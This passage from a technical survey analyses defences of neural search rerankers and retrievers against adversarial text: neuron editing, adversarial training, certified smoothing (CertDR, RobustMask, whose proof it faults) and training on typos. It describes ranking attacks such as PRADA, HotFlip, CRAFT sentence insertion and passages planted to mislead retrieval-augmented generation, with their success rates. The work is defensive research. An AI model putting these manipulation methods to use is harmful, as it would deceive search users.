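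The obvious remedy is to train on several attacks at once. Tamber and colleagues combined inserted text, HotFlip swaps, simple scrambling of letters and words, and small shifts in the numbers that represent each token. The success rate of inserted sentences fell to 0.3%, and a HotFlip attack took 151 steps on average instead of 62, though it still succeeded 94.5% of the time. Average nDCG@10 on unaltered text rose from 61.5 to 62.4. This may be partly because their loss for scrambled text, swaps and inserted sentences is zero unless the altered passage outscores its original, whereas vanilla adversarial training keeps lowering the altered passage's score even when it is already below the original's.

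### How neuron editing works

Liu and colleagues start from the idea that a small share of a network's neurons causes most of its weakness. Each layer of monoBERT and monoT5 contains a feed-forward network, which first computes a long list of activations:

$$m=\sigma(hW_1+b_1)$$

Here $h$ is the layer's current representation of the text, $W_1$ and $b_1$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Each entry of $m$ is the activation of one neuron.

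The first step is to find neurons that attacks disturb. The researchers attack 500 query-passage pairs, called the probe set, and run the reranker on each passage $d$ and its altered version $d'$. The vulnerability of neuron $i$ is the average of

$$V_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|m_i(q,d)-m_i(q,d')\big|\cdot\omega_i\Big]$$

where $\omega_i$ measures how strongly the ranking loss depends on that neuron. A neuron gets a high value only if attacks change its activation a lot and the change matters for the ranking.

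The second step is to choose 128 neurons. Taking the 128 highest values would be wasteful if many of these neurons fail on the same passages. The method therefore picks them one at a time and, at each turn, takes the neuron with the highest

$$\lambda V_i-(1-\lambda)\max_{j\in\mathcal{V}}\ \mathrm{sim}(u_i,u_j)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of neurons chosen so far, $u_i$ lists the shifts of neuron $i$ on all 500 pairs, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two such lists. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.7. This rule, called maximum marginal vulnerability, adapts a method search engines use to avoid near-duplicate results.

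Suppose the method has already chosen neuron A. Neuron B has a vulnerability of 0.85 and fails on nearly the same passages as A, with a similarity of 0.95. Neuron C has a vulnerability of 0.60, but its similarity to A is 0.20. B scores $0.595-0.285=0.31$ and C scores $0.42-0.06=0.36$, so the method chooses C next.

In the third step, the method changes the weights of the chosen neurons so that an attacked passage produces the same activations as the original. It measures the remaining difference with a loss and moves each weight a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that reduces it:

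$$L_{\text{rect}}=\sum_{n\in\mathcal{V}}\big\lVert f_n(d')-f_n(d)\big\rVert_2^2,\qquad \theta_n\leftarrow\theta_n-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\theta_n}L_{\text{rect}}\big)$$

where $f_n$ is the response of neuron $n$ and $\theta_n$ are its weights.

### Is it really training-free?

The method computes a loss and follows its gradient, which is training, if only of a small part of the network, although Liu and colleagues call it "training-free". The paper doesn't give the number of steps, but it is probably more than a few. With $\eta=5\times10^{-6}$ and 768 inputs that average 1 in size, one step changes a neuron's total input by at most 0.004.

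The claim that the method needs no adversarial data is also too strong, since the probe set consists of attacked passages. The paper understates the share of the network's parameters in the 128 neurons, which it gives as less than 0.01%. In the smaller standard version of BERT, each neuron has 768 incoming weights, so 128 neurons have about 98,000 of the 110 million parameters, which is still only 0.09%.

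Neuron editing is more accurately described as brief fine-tuning of a few neurons with a consistency loss. It is therefore more similar to PIAT than the paper's contrast between "data-centric" and "model-centric" defences suggests. Both penalise differences, PIAT between two rankings and neuron editing between two sets of activations. But only PIAT also trains on the ordinary ranking loss, which counteracts damage to clean accuracy. The neuron-editing loss would be zero even for a useless neuron that responded identically to every text, so only the tiny steps and the small number of neurons limit the damage.

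### Scores, ablations and costs

Neuron editing had the best MRR under attack and the lowest attack success rate in every test. It beat PIAT's MRR under attack by 1.1 to 1.5 points on MS MARCO and 2.6 to 3.1 on TREC 2019. For monoBERT on MS MARCO, with MARA in both training and testing, 39.2% of the attacked passages rose in the ranking with neuron editing, compared with 48.3% with PIAT. Its lead in clean accuracy is less consistent.

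| Reranker and queries | Standard, clean | Edited against MARA, clean | Edited against FSAP, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| monoBERT, MS MARCO | 38.3 | 38.8 | 38.2 |
| monoT5, MS MARCO | 39.4 | 39.5 | 38.4 |
| monoBERT, TREC 2019 | 82.5 | 83.9 | 82.3 |
| monoT5, TREC 2019 | 85.1 | 85.0 | 82.7 |

Like PIAT, neuron editing lowers clean accuracy when the training attack is FSAP, most clearly for monoT5, which falls from 85.1 to 82.7 on TREC 2019. It beats PIAT on clean lists in all four comparisons for monoBERT, but for monoT5 it ties once and loses three times. For monoT5 on MS MARCO, with FSAP in both training and testing, the gains from either defence start to outweigh the drop in clean accuracy when attacks affect about 14% of searches. So editing a few neurons doesn't avoid the trade-off. This is expected if FSAP does make some passages relevant, because the loss function treats every difference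 between the two versions as an error.

The experiment also tested another neuron-level method, SNS, which appears to be the one Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) described in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*. They identified the neurons in image classifiers that react most to attacks and trained the networks to keep those neurons stable. They also found that ordinary adversarial training makes neurons less sensitive, so the two approaches may change the network in much the same way. In the reranking test, SNS was more robust than PIAT but had lower clean accuracy than both PIAT and standard training in all eight comparisons. This contradicts the claim in the 2026 paper's summary that both neuron-level methods rank better than the defences that retrain the whole model.

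Liu and colleagues also tested two simpler versions of their own method, using monoBERT on MS MARCO with FSAP.

| Version | Clean MRR | MRR under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38.2 | 36.1 | 41.8% |
| 128 most vulnerable neurons, ignoring overlap | 38.0 | 35.5 | 43.6% |
| Chosen neurons switched off | 37.2 | 34.6 | 46.9% |

Avoiding overlap between neurons helps only a little. More surprisingly, switching the neurons off without adjusting their weights (last row) already gives a lower success rate than PIAT's 50.4% and nearly the same MRR under attack (PIAT's is 34.8). The chosen neurons seem to carry much of the attack's effect. They also carry useful information, since clean MRR drops by a full point without them. Nobody edited 128 randomly chosen neurons in the same way as a control, so it isn't clear how much the selection contributes.

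The method's clearest advantage is that it needs much less time and data than PIAT. In the same setting, it took 0.4 hours and 500 attacked pairs, whereas PIAT took 15 hours and a million altered passages. A search engine could respond to a new attack within an hour. But the comparison doesn't show that neuron editing itself saves the time, because PIAT might also work with far less data. Running PIAT on the same 500 pairs would test this.

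### Attackers who adapt

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of neurons may be biased towards the attack that produced the probe set. They also warn that an edited model may develop new weak points, which an adaptive attacker could look for. They suggest repeated monitoring but didn't test an attacker who knows about the edits. They don't say whether they reran MARA and FSAP against each defended model, so the attacks may have been outdated, which was also a concern with the first PIAT test.

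*SilentRetrieval* (2026), which covers passages planted for retrieval-augmented generation, also has incomplete tests against adaptive attackers. Adding a small reranker after the retriever reduced the share of queries with a planted passage in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and two stronger rerankers reduced it to 68.9% and 68.4%. But only the small reranker was tested against an attacker who takes it into account, so the stronger rerankers' results may not hold against such an attacker.

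Attacks have also become stronger since PRADA. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) describes CRAFT, a language model trained to write a single sentence to insert into a passage. On MS MARCO, CRAFT lifted 44.5% of passages from ranks 51 to 100 into the top ten, compared with 1.2% for PRADA. It succeeded with 22.2% of passages from the very bottom of a list of 1,000. When the reranker was a large language model, it succeeded with 19.0% of passages from ranks 51 to 100. None of these rerankers had been adversarially trained.

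## Certified defences by random substitution and masking

CRAFT lifted passages that PRADA couldn't, and a defence that has only passed tests may still fail against a new attack. Certified defences come with a proof that no attack of a specified kind can succeed. For rerankers, the usual guarantee is certified top-K robustness, which means that no allowed change to the documents below rank K can move any of them into the top K. CertDR offers this guarantee for a small share of queries and loses a good deal of clean accuracy. A newer method, RobustMask, keeps most of the clean accuracy, but its published proof contains an error.

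### Ranking by an average

Both methods use randomized smoothing. The defender makes many randomly altered copies $R$ of each document, scores every copy with the reranker $f$, and ranks documents by their average score:

$$\bar f(q,d)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\Pi_d}\,f(q,R)$$

$\Pi_d$ is the distribution of random copies of $d$. If an attacker changes $d$ only a little, most copies could have come from either version. Identical copies get identical scores, so the attack can change the average score only through copies that the two versions don't share. This argument holds for any network whose scores lie between 0 and 1.

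CertDR, which Wu and colleagues introduced in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, adapts SAFER from classification to ranking. It starts from the list of synonyms the attacker may use. For each word $w$ it takes a set $T_w$ of the closest ones, and it builds a copy by replacing every word with a random draw from its set. Let $o_w$ be the share of $T_w$ that also belongs to the set of $w$'s synonym, for the synonym with the smallest overlap. Even if the attacker replaces every word, the average score can't rise by more than

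$$o_d=1-\prod_{w\in d}o_w$$

Suppose "cheap" and all its synonyms have the same synonym set, {cheap, inexpensive, affordable}. Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" doesn't help the attacker, because CertDR draws from the same three words either way, and the overlap is 1. But if "hotel" has the set {hotel, inn, motel, lodge} and "inn" has {inn, hotel, pub, tavern}, the overlap is only one half. If no other word has synonyms and no other substitute for "hotel" has a smaller overlap, the score can rise by up to 0.5.

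CertDR certifies a list if the document at rank K leads the next one by more than any lower document could gain:

$$\bar f(q,d_K)-\bar f(q,d_{K+1})>\max_{d\ \text{below}\ K}o_d$$

Nobody can average over all possible copies, so Wu and colleagues scored 1,000 per document. This adds a sampling error of 0.086, which the lead also has to cover. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and a list that doesn't qualify has up to a 5% chance of passing.

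### Few certificates, at a high price

This condition is hard to meet. In a passage of 58 words, an overlap of 0.99 for every word allows the score to rise by 0.44. Sampling error also makes the condition hard to meet. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so in a list of 100 documents, at most 11 of the 99 gaps between consecutive scores can be larger than 0.086.

With BERT on MS MARCO passages, CertDR certified 14.0% of 200 queries at K=1, 9.5% at K=10 and 3.0% at K=20. The share didn't fall at every step. It rose from 7.5% at K=4 to 15.0% at K=5, because the fifth passage can be able to overtake the fourth even when no lower-ranked passage can overtake the fifth.

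Accuracy on clean text falls because the reranker has to judge texts full of odd synonyms. On MS MARCO's longer web documents, smoothing an ordinary BERT cut clean MRR@10 from 0.4428 to 0.2259. Wu and colleagues then trained BERT on randomly altered documents with the hinge loss, which raised the score to 0.3635, still 18% below the original. In their test of PIAT on passages, Liu and colleagues found similar losses for CertDR: 16% for BERT (from 0.3831 to 0.3202), 14% for PROP and 26% for ConvKNRM. Vanilla adversarial training lowered the same BERT's score by only 2%.

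Even on certified lists, 57.4% of the passages that PRADA attacked rose in rank. This is consistent with the proof because the certificates were for K=5, so a passage could climb from rank 60 to rank 12 without entering the top five. The undefended rate was 91.4%, but that covers all 200 queries, while the 57.4% covers only the certified ones, about 30. For web documents the rate was 40.0%, apparently from just six queries.

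Liu and colleagues suggest that the certificate explains why CertDR's MRR hardly falls under attack. But so few lists are certified that most of the stability probably comes from the averaging and the noisy training.

The proof also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call this unrealistic. An attacker can use a longer list, generate replacements with a language model, or misspell words.

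### Hiding most of the words

RanMASK, a defence for text classifiers by Zeng and colleagues, needs no list of substitute words. It replaces randomly chosen words with the placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during pre-training, classifies many such copies, and takes a vote. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reranking in *RobustMask*. They trained BERT on pairs of partly masked passages to give the more relevant one the higher score. At search time, the smoothed model ranks each passage by its average score over many masked copies.

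Suppose an attacker has changed two words of a ten-word passage, and each masked copy keeps three words. There are 120 ways to choose the three, of which 56 include neither changed word, 56 include one, and 8 include both. So 47% of the possible copies are identical to copies of the original passage, and 7% contain the whole attack.

In general, if the attacker changes $R$ of $T$ words and each copy keeps $k$, the share of copies with at least one changed word is

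$$\Delta=1-\binom{T-R}{k}\Big/\binom{T}{k}$$

The table applies this reasoning to an average MS MARCO passage of 58 words in which PRADA has changed five.

| Words masked | Words kept | Copies with no changed word | Copies with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 60% | 23 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 6 | 57% | under 0.001% |

The last column suggests why moderate masking can help in practice, since one or two of the five words often can't mislead the model alone. A proof has to assume that they can. A majority vote is then certain to hold only if more than half of the copies contain no changed word, which here requires something like 90% masking. (Very light masking may not help even in practice: in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), hiding ten random tokens had almost no effect on whether a retriever returned a planted text.)

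Whether a model can work with so few words depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues masked 90% of the words and still sorted news by topic with 91.1% accuracy, compared with 96.2% at 40% masking. They also certified over half of the texts against any change to five words. On the sentiment of film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% at light masking to 49.6%, no better than guessing, because a single word often decides the answer. Searches probably include both kinds of task, since a few words may show that a passage is about vitamin D but not whether it gives the right dose.

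### The error in RobustMask's proof

RobustMask's theorem limits how much the average score can rise when an attacker changes $R$ words:

$$g(x')-g(x)<\alpha\,\beta\,\Delta,\qquad \alpha=1\Big/\binom{T}{k}$$

Here $g$ is the smoothed score, $x$ and $x'$ are the original and attacked texts, and $\beta$ is the average score of the copies of $x'$ that contain a changed word. The factor $\alpha$, the probability of one particular choice of words to keep, shouldn't be there because $\Delta$ already accounts for these probabilities.

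In the ten-word example, if a reranker scores a copy 1 when it contains a changed word and 0 otherwise, the attack raises the average score from 0 to 0.53, but the formula allows a rise of only 0.004. For a passage of 58 words with 23 kept, $\alpha$ is about $10^{-16}$. A certificate then requires little more than the passage at rank K scoring higher than the next one, which is true of every ranked list.

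A second problem with $\beta$ is that the published algorithm estimates it from masked copies of the clean passage, although the attacker may have chosen words that make the attacked copies score much higher. Zeng and colleagues avoid this in their classifier proof by limiting how many votes the correct label can lose, and those votes can be counted on clean text. Dropping $\alpha$ and setting $\beta$ to 1 could repair RobustMask. The passage at rank K would then need a lead of more than $\Delta$.

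Liu, Chen and colleagues report that RobustMask certifies 58% of queries at K=10, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. Nearly every list would have passed the printed condition, so they can't simply have applied it. They also don't state the masking rate or the number of changed words behind the 58%, so the figure isn't good evidence of a guarantee.

Even with a correct proof, the two percentages would measure different things. CertDR's certificate covers changes to every word, but only to listed synonyms, while RobustMask's covers any replacement of a limited number of words. Certifying against one changed word is much easier than certifying against ten.

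Their claim to certify over 20% of top-10 candidates against changes to 30% of the text is even harder to believe. If 30% of the words have changed, two randomly kept words are both unchanged less than half the time, so a vote is certain to hold only if masking leaves a single word. If the method averages scores instead and keeps six of 58 words, the passage at rank K would need a lead of almost 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zeng and colleagues could certify half of their news texts against changes to at most about 12% of the words.

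### Two estimates of CertDR's clean cost

Liu, Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on clean MS MARCO data fell by 1% to 2% with RobustMask and 3% to 5% with CertDR, far less than the 16% in the PIAT test. Their own scores, out of 100, explain much of the difference. PairLM is the pair-trained BERT model that they smoothed.

| Reranker | Clean MRR@10 | Clean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35.2 | 41.5 |
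| PairLM | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| PairLM, 30% masking | 34.0 | 40.2 |
| PairLM, 60% masking | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| PairLM, CertDR | 31.9 | 36.9 |

The quoted losses match the table if they are in points, not percentages, and are measured against the BERT model in the first row. CertDR scores 3.3 points lower than that model on MRR and 4.6 lower on nDCG, while masking scores 1.1 to 1.3 points lower. Compared with PairLM, masking loses at most 0.3 points, while CertDR loses 2.4 points of MRR (7%) and 3.5 of nDCG (9%).

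In the PIAT test, CertDR lost 6.3 points of MRR, so units explain only part of the gap. The rest comes from the undefended BERT, which scored 35.2 in one paper and 38.3 in the other, while CertDR's score on clean text was almost the same in both, at 31.9 and 32.0. The test queries were probably about equally hard, since BM25 scored 18.7 both times. For a search engine that could use the stronger BERT, the 6.3-point loss is the relevant one. RobustMask would also compare less well with that model, scoring about four points below it, though masking a stronger reranker might give a better result.

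### Masking compared with adversarial training

Liu, Chen and colleagues also write that RobustMask reduces PRADA's success from 57.4% to 16.7%. The 57.4% is CertDR's published rate on certified lists, not the rate without a defence, and the 16.7% doesn't appear in the paper's results tables. Those tables give attack success rates on TREC 2019 queries, although they are captioned as defence success rates. The attacks could change at most 5% of the text.

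| BERT reranker | Keyword stuffing, top 10 | PRADA, top 10 | PRADA, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.9% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial training on shifted word vectors | 73.8% | 38.1% | 64.3% |
| Adversarial training on inserted phrases | 57.1% | 31.0% | 50.0% |
| 30% masking | 64.3% | 38.1% | 28.6% |
| 60% masking | 33.3% | 33.3% | 23.8% |
| 90% masking | 11.9% | 23.8% | 21.4% |

Masking does much better than adversarial training against PRADA at top 20. At top 10, training on inserted phrases beats both 30% and 60% masking. The percentages are nearly all multiples of 1/42, so each seems to be based on about 42 passages. If so, 31.0% and 33.3% differ by one passage. Neither kind of adversarial training used PRADA's examples, and PIAT wasn't in the comparison, so the table doesn't show how masking compares with the best adversarial training.

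Masking lowered clean scores less than training on shifted word vectors did, but this comparison again rests on few queries. On TREC 2019, training on shifted word vectors lowered MRR from 87.1 to 82.6, while masking lowered PairLM's from 85.7 to 84.5 or 83.6. Masking 90% of words gave the strongest protection, but the table of clean scores stops at 60%. With BGE, a dense retrieval model, 90% masking reduced the success of all four attacks to zero at top 10. A model that could no longer tell passages apart might produce the same result, so it means little without a clean score.

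Smoothing, unlike adversarial training, also makes every search slower, because a reranker can't score the copies in advance. With 50 copies of each of 100 candidates, it needs 5,000 passes through the network instead of 100, and CertDR's 1,000 copies would take 100,000. Liu, Chen and colleagues call RobustMask's overhead low but give no timings. They compared 50, 100 and 200 copies only on TREC 2019 because the larger MS MARCO test took too long. MRR hardly changed, so 50 copies may be enough for ranking. But the certificate would be weak, because CertDR's sampling error of 0.086 would grow to about 0.38 with so few copies.

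Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-Aware Retrieval Defense*, also consider certification with many copies impractical. They use masking to make the ranking less sensitive to the removal of any word, and report an MRR up to 29.4% higher than the best earlier defence.

### Outside the guarantee

A top-10 certificate remains valid even if a spam page moves from eighth place to first, displacing the only relevant passage. Wu and colleagues leave a guarantee for the order within the top K to future work.

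Both proofs also compare texts word by word, in fixed positions. A word inserted at the front shifts all the others, so one insertion can count as a change to nearly every word. To test keyword stuffing, Liu, Chen and colleagues put the extra words at the front of a passage and cut the same length from its end. RobustMask's resistance to this attack, and to the sentences that CRAFT inserts, is therefore a test result that the certificate doesn't cover. Altered queries are outside the proofs too, and so are planted passages, which have no original version to compare with.

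A search query can also be certified when its ranking is poor. Zeng and colleagues count a text as certified only if the classifier labels it correctly. The share of certified queries in search doesn't depend on relevance, so a list with ten irrelevant passages at the top can still count as a success. A more useful measure would count only certified queries with a relevant passage in the top K.

Protection against *any* change to a few words also forces the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated with edited digits. If the owner of the passage at rank 11 corrects a wrong number, a reranker with a valid top-10 certificate against one-word changes can't move the passage into the top 10, even if it is now the best answer. CertDR has less of this problem because it only has to withstand substitutions from a list of synonyms.

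## Embedding noise and misspelled queries in first-stage retrievers

CertDR and vanilla adversarial training both made rerankers less accurate on clean text. Two other ways of training on altered inputs, tested mainly on retrievers, barely reduce clean accuracy and sometimes raise it. One slightly shifts the vectors that represent the text, and the other adds spelling mistakes to the training queries. Neither searches for misleading words, which keeps the compute needed for training low but limits protection against a determined attacker.

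### Shifting vectors instead of words

A neural network converts words into vectors before it does anything else with them. A vector, unlike a word, can change by an arbitrarily small amount, so the attacker's half of the min-max problem has a cheap approximate solution. Let $x$ be the vector input, $J$ the ranking loss and $g=\nabla_x J$ its gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. A small shift $\eta$ changes the loss by about $g^{\top}\eta$, so the most harmful shift of size $\epsilon$ is

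$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

The first formula applies if $\epsilon$ limits the change in each coordinate, and the second if it limits the length of the whole shift. The first is known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and comes from work on images. Park and Chang (2018), in *Adversarial Sampling and Training for Semi-Supervised Information Retrieval*, used the second for search. They minimised the combined loss

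$$J(q,d,y;\theta)+\alpha\,J(q+\eta_q,\ d+\eta_d,\ y;\theta)$$

where $q$ and $d$ are the vectors of the query and the document, $y$ is the relevance label, and $\alpha$ is 1. Finding the shift takes one gradient, whereas PRADA needs a new ranking after every trial swap.

Putting the FGSM shift into the loss shows why this training can help on clean text:

$$J(x+\eta)\approx J(x)+\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$$

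The second term penalises a steep loss. If each of 768 coordinates has a gradient of 0.1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the worst shift raises the loss by 0.77, while a shift of the same size with random signs typically changes it by only 0.03. Training can reduce the penalty only by making the loss flatter around each example. A model with a flat loss treats similar texts similarly, including texts it has never seen, so the penalty acts as a regulariser, discouraging the model from memorising its training examples.

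The shifted vectors need not match any real text. Park and Chang shift the code that identifies a word, so the network receives a weighted mixture of words. Their example is "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should land near "queen". Adding a fixed-size shift to the word vectors themselves lets the model make those vectors so long that the shift no longer matters. Park and Chang's method prevents this because longer word vectors also make the shift larger.

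The tiny, artificial shifts are good for clean accuracy because a small enough shift leaves the relevance label correct. But their size limits the protection they give against attacks. The vectors of two synonyms may be much further apart than $\epsilon$, and a loss that is flat within $\epsilon$ does not guarantee that the model will withstand a swap between them.

Lupart and Clinchant (2023) tried FGSM on dense BERT-based retrievers and on sparse ones, which represent a text by weights on individual words. They trained both kinds with and without distillation, in which a model learns to copy the scores of a stronger one. For several of these retrievers, FGSM improved results on text like the training data, on unfamiliar kinds of text and on misspelled queries. The gain on misspelled queries suggests that the flatter loss helps with a kind of change that FGSM doesn't imitate.

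However, training on shifted vectors lowered a BERT reranker's clean MRR in the RobustMask experiments, although that test used only a few dozen queries.

### Harder examples for small training sets

Park and Chang combined the shift with adversarial sampling. In their data, each query has a few documents known to be relevant and many without labels. Most of the unlabelled documents are so obviously irrelevant that a model learns little from them. The method therefore draws an unlabelled document $d$ with probability proportional to $e^{f(q,d)/\tau}$, where $f$ is the model's current score and a small $\tau$ concentrates the sampling on the highest-scoring documents. It pairs this document with a relevant one, shifts the vectors in the direction that raises the loss most, and trains on the pair with and without the shift.

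They called this AdvIR. A variant, AdvIR-SVAT, needs no labels for the second term and instead penalises the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the shift. This is a consistency loss like PIAT's, but it covers one document at a time instead of a whole list.

The main baseline was IRGAN, in which one network picks difficult unlabelled documents, without altering them, and another learns to tell them from relevant ones. The web search data had 784 queries, each with about five labelled and 1,000 unlabelled documents, and each query-document pair was represented by 46 numbers. The other tasks were recommending films and finding the one correct answer to an insurance question among 500 candidates. All three tasks involve ranking a given set of candidates, and the models were much smaller than BERT.

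| Task | Measure | IRGAN | AdvIR | AdvIR-SVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | nDCG@5 | 0.2185 | 0.2568 | 0.2538 |
| Web search | nDCG@10 | 0.2473 | 0.2696 | 0.2593 |
| Films | nDCG@5 | 0.4010 | 0.4353 | 0.4383 |
| Insurance, first test set | Precision@1 | 0.6478 | 0.6489 | 0.6517 |
| Insurance, second test set | Precision@1 | 0.6028 | 0.6150 | 0.6133 |

The gains in web search and film recommendation were significant, but those on insurance questions were not. The web search test seems to have used only 105 queries, since nearly all the precision scores for the top three results are multiples of 1/315. If so, AdvIR placed 74 relevant documents in the top three and IRGAN placed 61. In the top ten, AdvIR placed 137 and IRGAN 135, so AdvIR mostly moved relevant documents higher within the top ten.

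Park and Chang didn't train the same model with the shift switched off, so it's hard to say how much the shift contributed. The closest comparison is RankNet, an older model with a similar network and the same kind of pairwise loss, which had an nDCG@5 of 0.1709 in web search. AdvIR still beat IRGAN when it drew its unlabelled documents at random, so the harder sampling can't explain the whole gain.

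AdvIR also beat IRGAN's nDCG@5 in web search with only 5% of the labelled data. Tsipras and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training improved the clean accuracy of image classifiers when examples were scarce. This benefit may not carry over to MS MARCO, which has hundreds of thousands of training queries. Park and Chang also did not attack their models, so their results cover only clean accuracy.

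### Why typos mislead a retriever

BERT splits each word into pieces from a fixed list rather than reading it letter by letter, so a typo can change the pieces. *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022) identifies this step as the root cause of dense retrievers' difficulty with typos. Some typos are harmless. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) points out that "robustnessd" still starts with the pieces "robust" and "ness", followed by a stray "d". But a typo in the middle of a rare name may leave no familiar piece.

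Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas added random typos to the MS MARCO queries, which average about six words. The MRR@10 of a standard dense retriever fell from 28.1 to 15.1 out of 100. Recall in the top 1,000, the share of relevant passages that the retriever found, fell from 93.4% to 74.0%. A reranker can't repair this loss, because it only reorders the passages that the retriever returns.

### Four ways to train on typos

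The simplest remedy is data augmentation. In *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) misspelled each training query with 50% probability, leaving the relevant passage and the loss unchanged. This is the counterpart of vanilla adversarial training, with random changes instead of adversarially chosen ones. It made both retrievers and rerankers more robust to typos.

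Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas added a contrastive loss that applies only to queries. It pulls the vector of a misspelled query towards the vector of its correctly spelled version and away from the vectors of other queries.

Self-teaching, from Zhuang and Zuccon's 2022 paper, works on scores instead of vectors. It adds a KL loss like PIAT's to the ordinary ranking loss, pulling the score distribution over passages for the misspelled query towards the distribution for the clean one. Zhuang and Zuccon also replaced BERT with CharacterBERT, which builds each word's vector from its letters.

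Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023) propose the fourth method, dual self-teaching, in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*. The method also applies the ordinary loss and the KL loss in the other direction, from each passage to the queries in the batch, and it uses 40 misspelled versions of each query instead of one. They retrained all the methods in the same setup, so the comparison is fairer than one between separately published scores. The table gives MRR@10 on the 6,980 MS MARCO development queries. For the typo columns, they misspelled each query in ten ways and averaged the results.

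| Training | BERT, clean | BERT, typos | CharacterBERT, clean | CharacterBERT, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.321 | 0.162 |
| Augmentation | 0.334 | 0.227 | 0.326 | 0.258 |
| Augmentation and contrastive loss | 0.335 | 0.234 | 0.330 | 0.263 |
| Self-teaching | 0.333 | 0.237 | 0.332 | 0.274 |
| Dual self-teaching | 0.336 | 0.260 | 0.332 | 0.288 |

No method lowers MRR on clean queries with either encoder, but the gains are small. For BERT, augmentation adds 0.003, about as much as moving the relevant passage from second place to first for 42 of the 6,980 queries.

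Reading words letter by letter helps only slightly on its own, which suggests that word splitting is only part of the problem. Without typo training, CharacterBERT scores 0.019 higher than BERT on misspelled queries and 0.010 lower on clean ones. Adding typos to BERT's training data, by contrast, raises its score on misspelled queries by 0.084. When both models are trained with typos, CharacterBERT's lead grows to about 0.03. The best combination still loses 13% of its MRR to typos, compared with 57% for standard BERT.

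It is less clear that augmentation preserves accuracy on clean queries in DL-Typo, a smaller test made up of 60 misspelled queries from real users and hand-corrected versions of them. On the corrected versions, augmentation lowered BERT's MRR from 0.873 to 0.806 and CharacterBERT's from 0.832 to 0.783. But BERT's drop is equivalent to the first relevant result slipping from first place to second on only eight queries, and its nDCG@10 stayed at 0.682. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas got similarly mixed results on a set of real Google questions. The share of clean questions with an answer in the top five fell from 67.3% to 66.5% with augmentation, but rose to 67.5% when they added the contrastive loss.

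### Aligning the ranking with a frozen model

Misspelling is only one way people vary a query. *Towards Robust Dense Retrieval via Local Ranking Alignment* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2022) used eight kinds of change, including extra punctuation, translation into German and back, synonyms, and swapped words. Its method, RoDR, first trains a retriever on clean queries and freezes it. A second retriever starts as a copy of the first and trains only on altered queries. In addition to the ordinary loss, it has an alignment loss, again a KL loss, that pulls its shares for the altered query towards the frozen model's shares for the clean one, across all passages in the training batch. A similar loss with a smaller weight compares how close each passage is to the different queries in the batch.

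Chen, Luo and colleagues also replaced the irrelevant training passages. They took the first retriever's from BM25's results and the second's from the first retriever's top 1,000, which are harder to tell from relevant passages. The table gives MRR@10 on MS MARCO, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Clean | Typos | Average of all eight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.4 | 15.5 | 26.1 |
| Altered queries only | 32.5 | 22.0 | 27.8 |
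| Standard, then altered queries | 33.0 | 22.5 | 28.2 |
| RoDR without alignment | 34.3 | not given | 29.7 |
| RoDR without the ordinary loss | 33.8 | not given | 29.6 |
| RoDR | 34.9 | 25.0 | 30.4 |

In the second row, clean MRR didn't fall even though Chen, Luo and colleagues replaced every training query with an altered version, except the few that a given change couldn't apply to.

RoDR gains 2.5 points on clean queries, but most of that gain doesn't come from consistency. A second round of training accounts for 0.6 points (from 32.4 to 33.0). Without either alignment loss, RoDR still scores 34.3. The harder irrelevant passages seem to be the only remaining difference from the third row, so they probably account for 1.3 points. Alignment adds the last 0.6. When Chen, Luo and colleagues applied RoDR to three retrievers that already had more advanced training, the clean gains were only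 0.7 to 1.1 points. It is similarly unclear how much of PIAT's gain on clean text comes from consistency.

Alignment does help somewhat, however. In a test on 200 questions from another dataset, ANTIQUE, and human-checked variations of them, training on altered queries alone hardly helped, while RoDR raised nDCG@10 from 27.1 to 29.0 on the original questions and from 25.5 to 27.3 on the variations.

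The fixed target also makes training safer. Without the ordinary ranking loss, RoDR still reaches 33.8 on clean queries, more than the 32.4 of the frozen model it copies. Dual self-teaching takes its target from the model being trained, and when Tasawong and colleagues removed its ordinary query-to-passage loss, clean MRR fell from 0.336 to 0.114. They blocked gradients through the target, so the model couldn't lower the loss by directly spoiling its clean ranking. But nothing else trained it to rank passages well for clean queries, and the ranking it copied was poor. The same could happen to PIAT without its ordinary loss.

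### Random typos and chosen ones

PIAT and self-teaching have the same kind of target but use different altered inputs. If $D$ measures how much two rankings by the same model differ, the two goals are roughly

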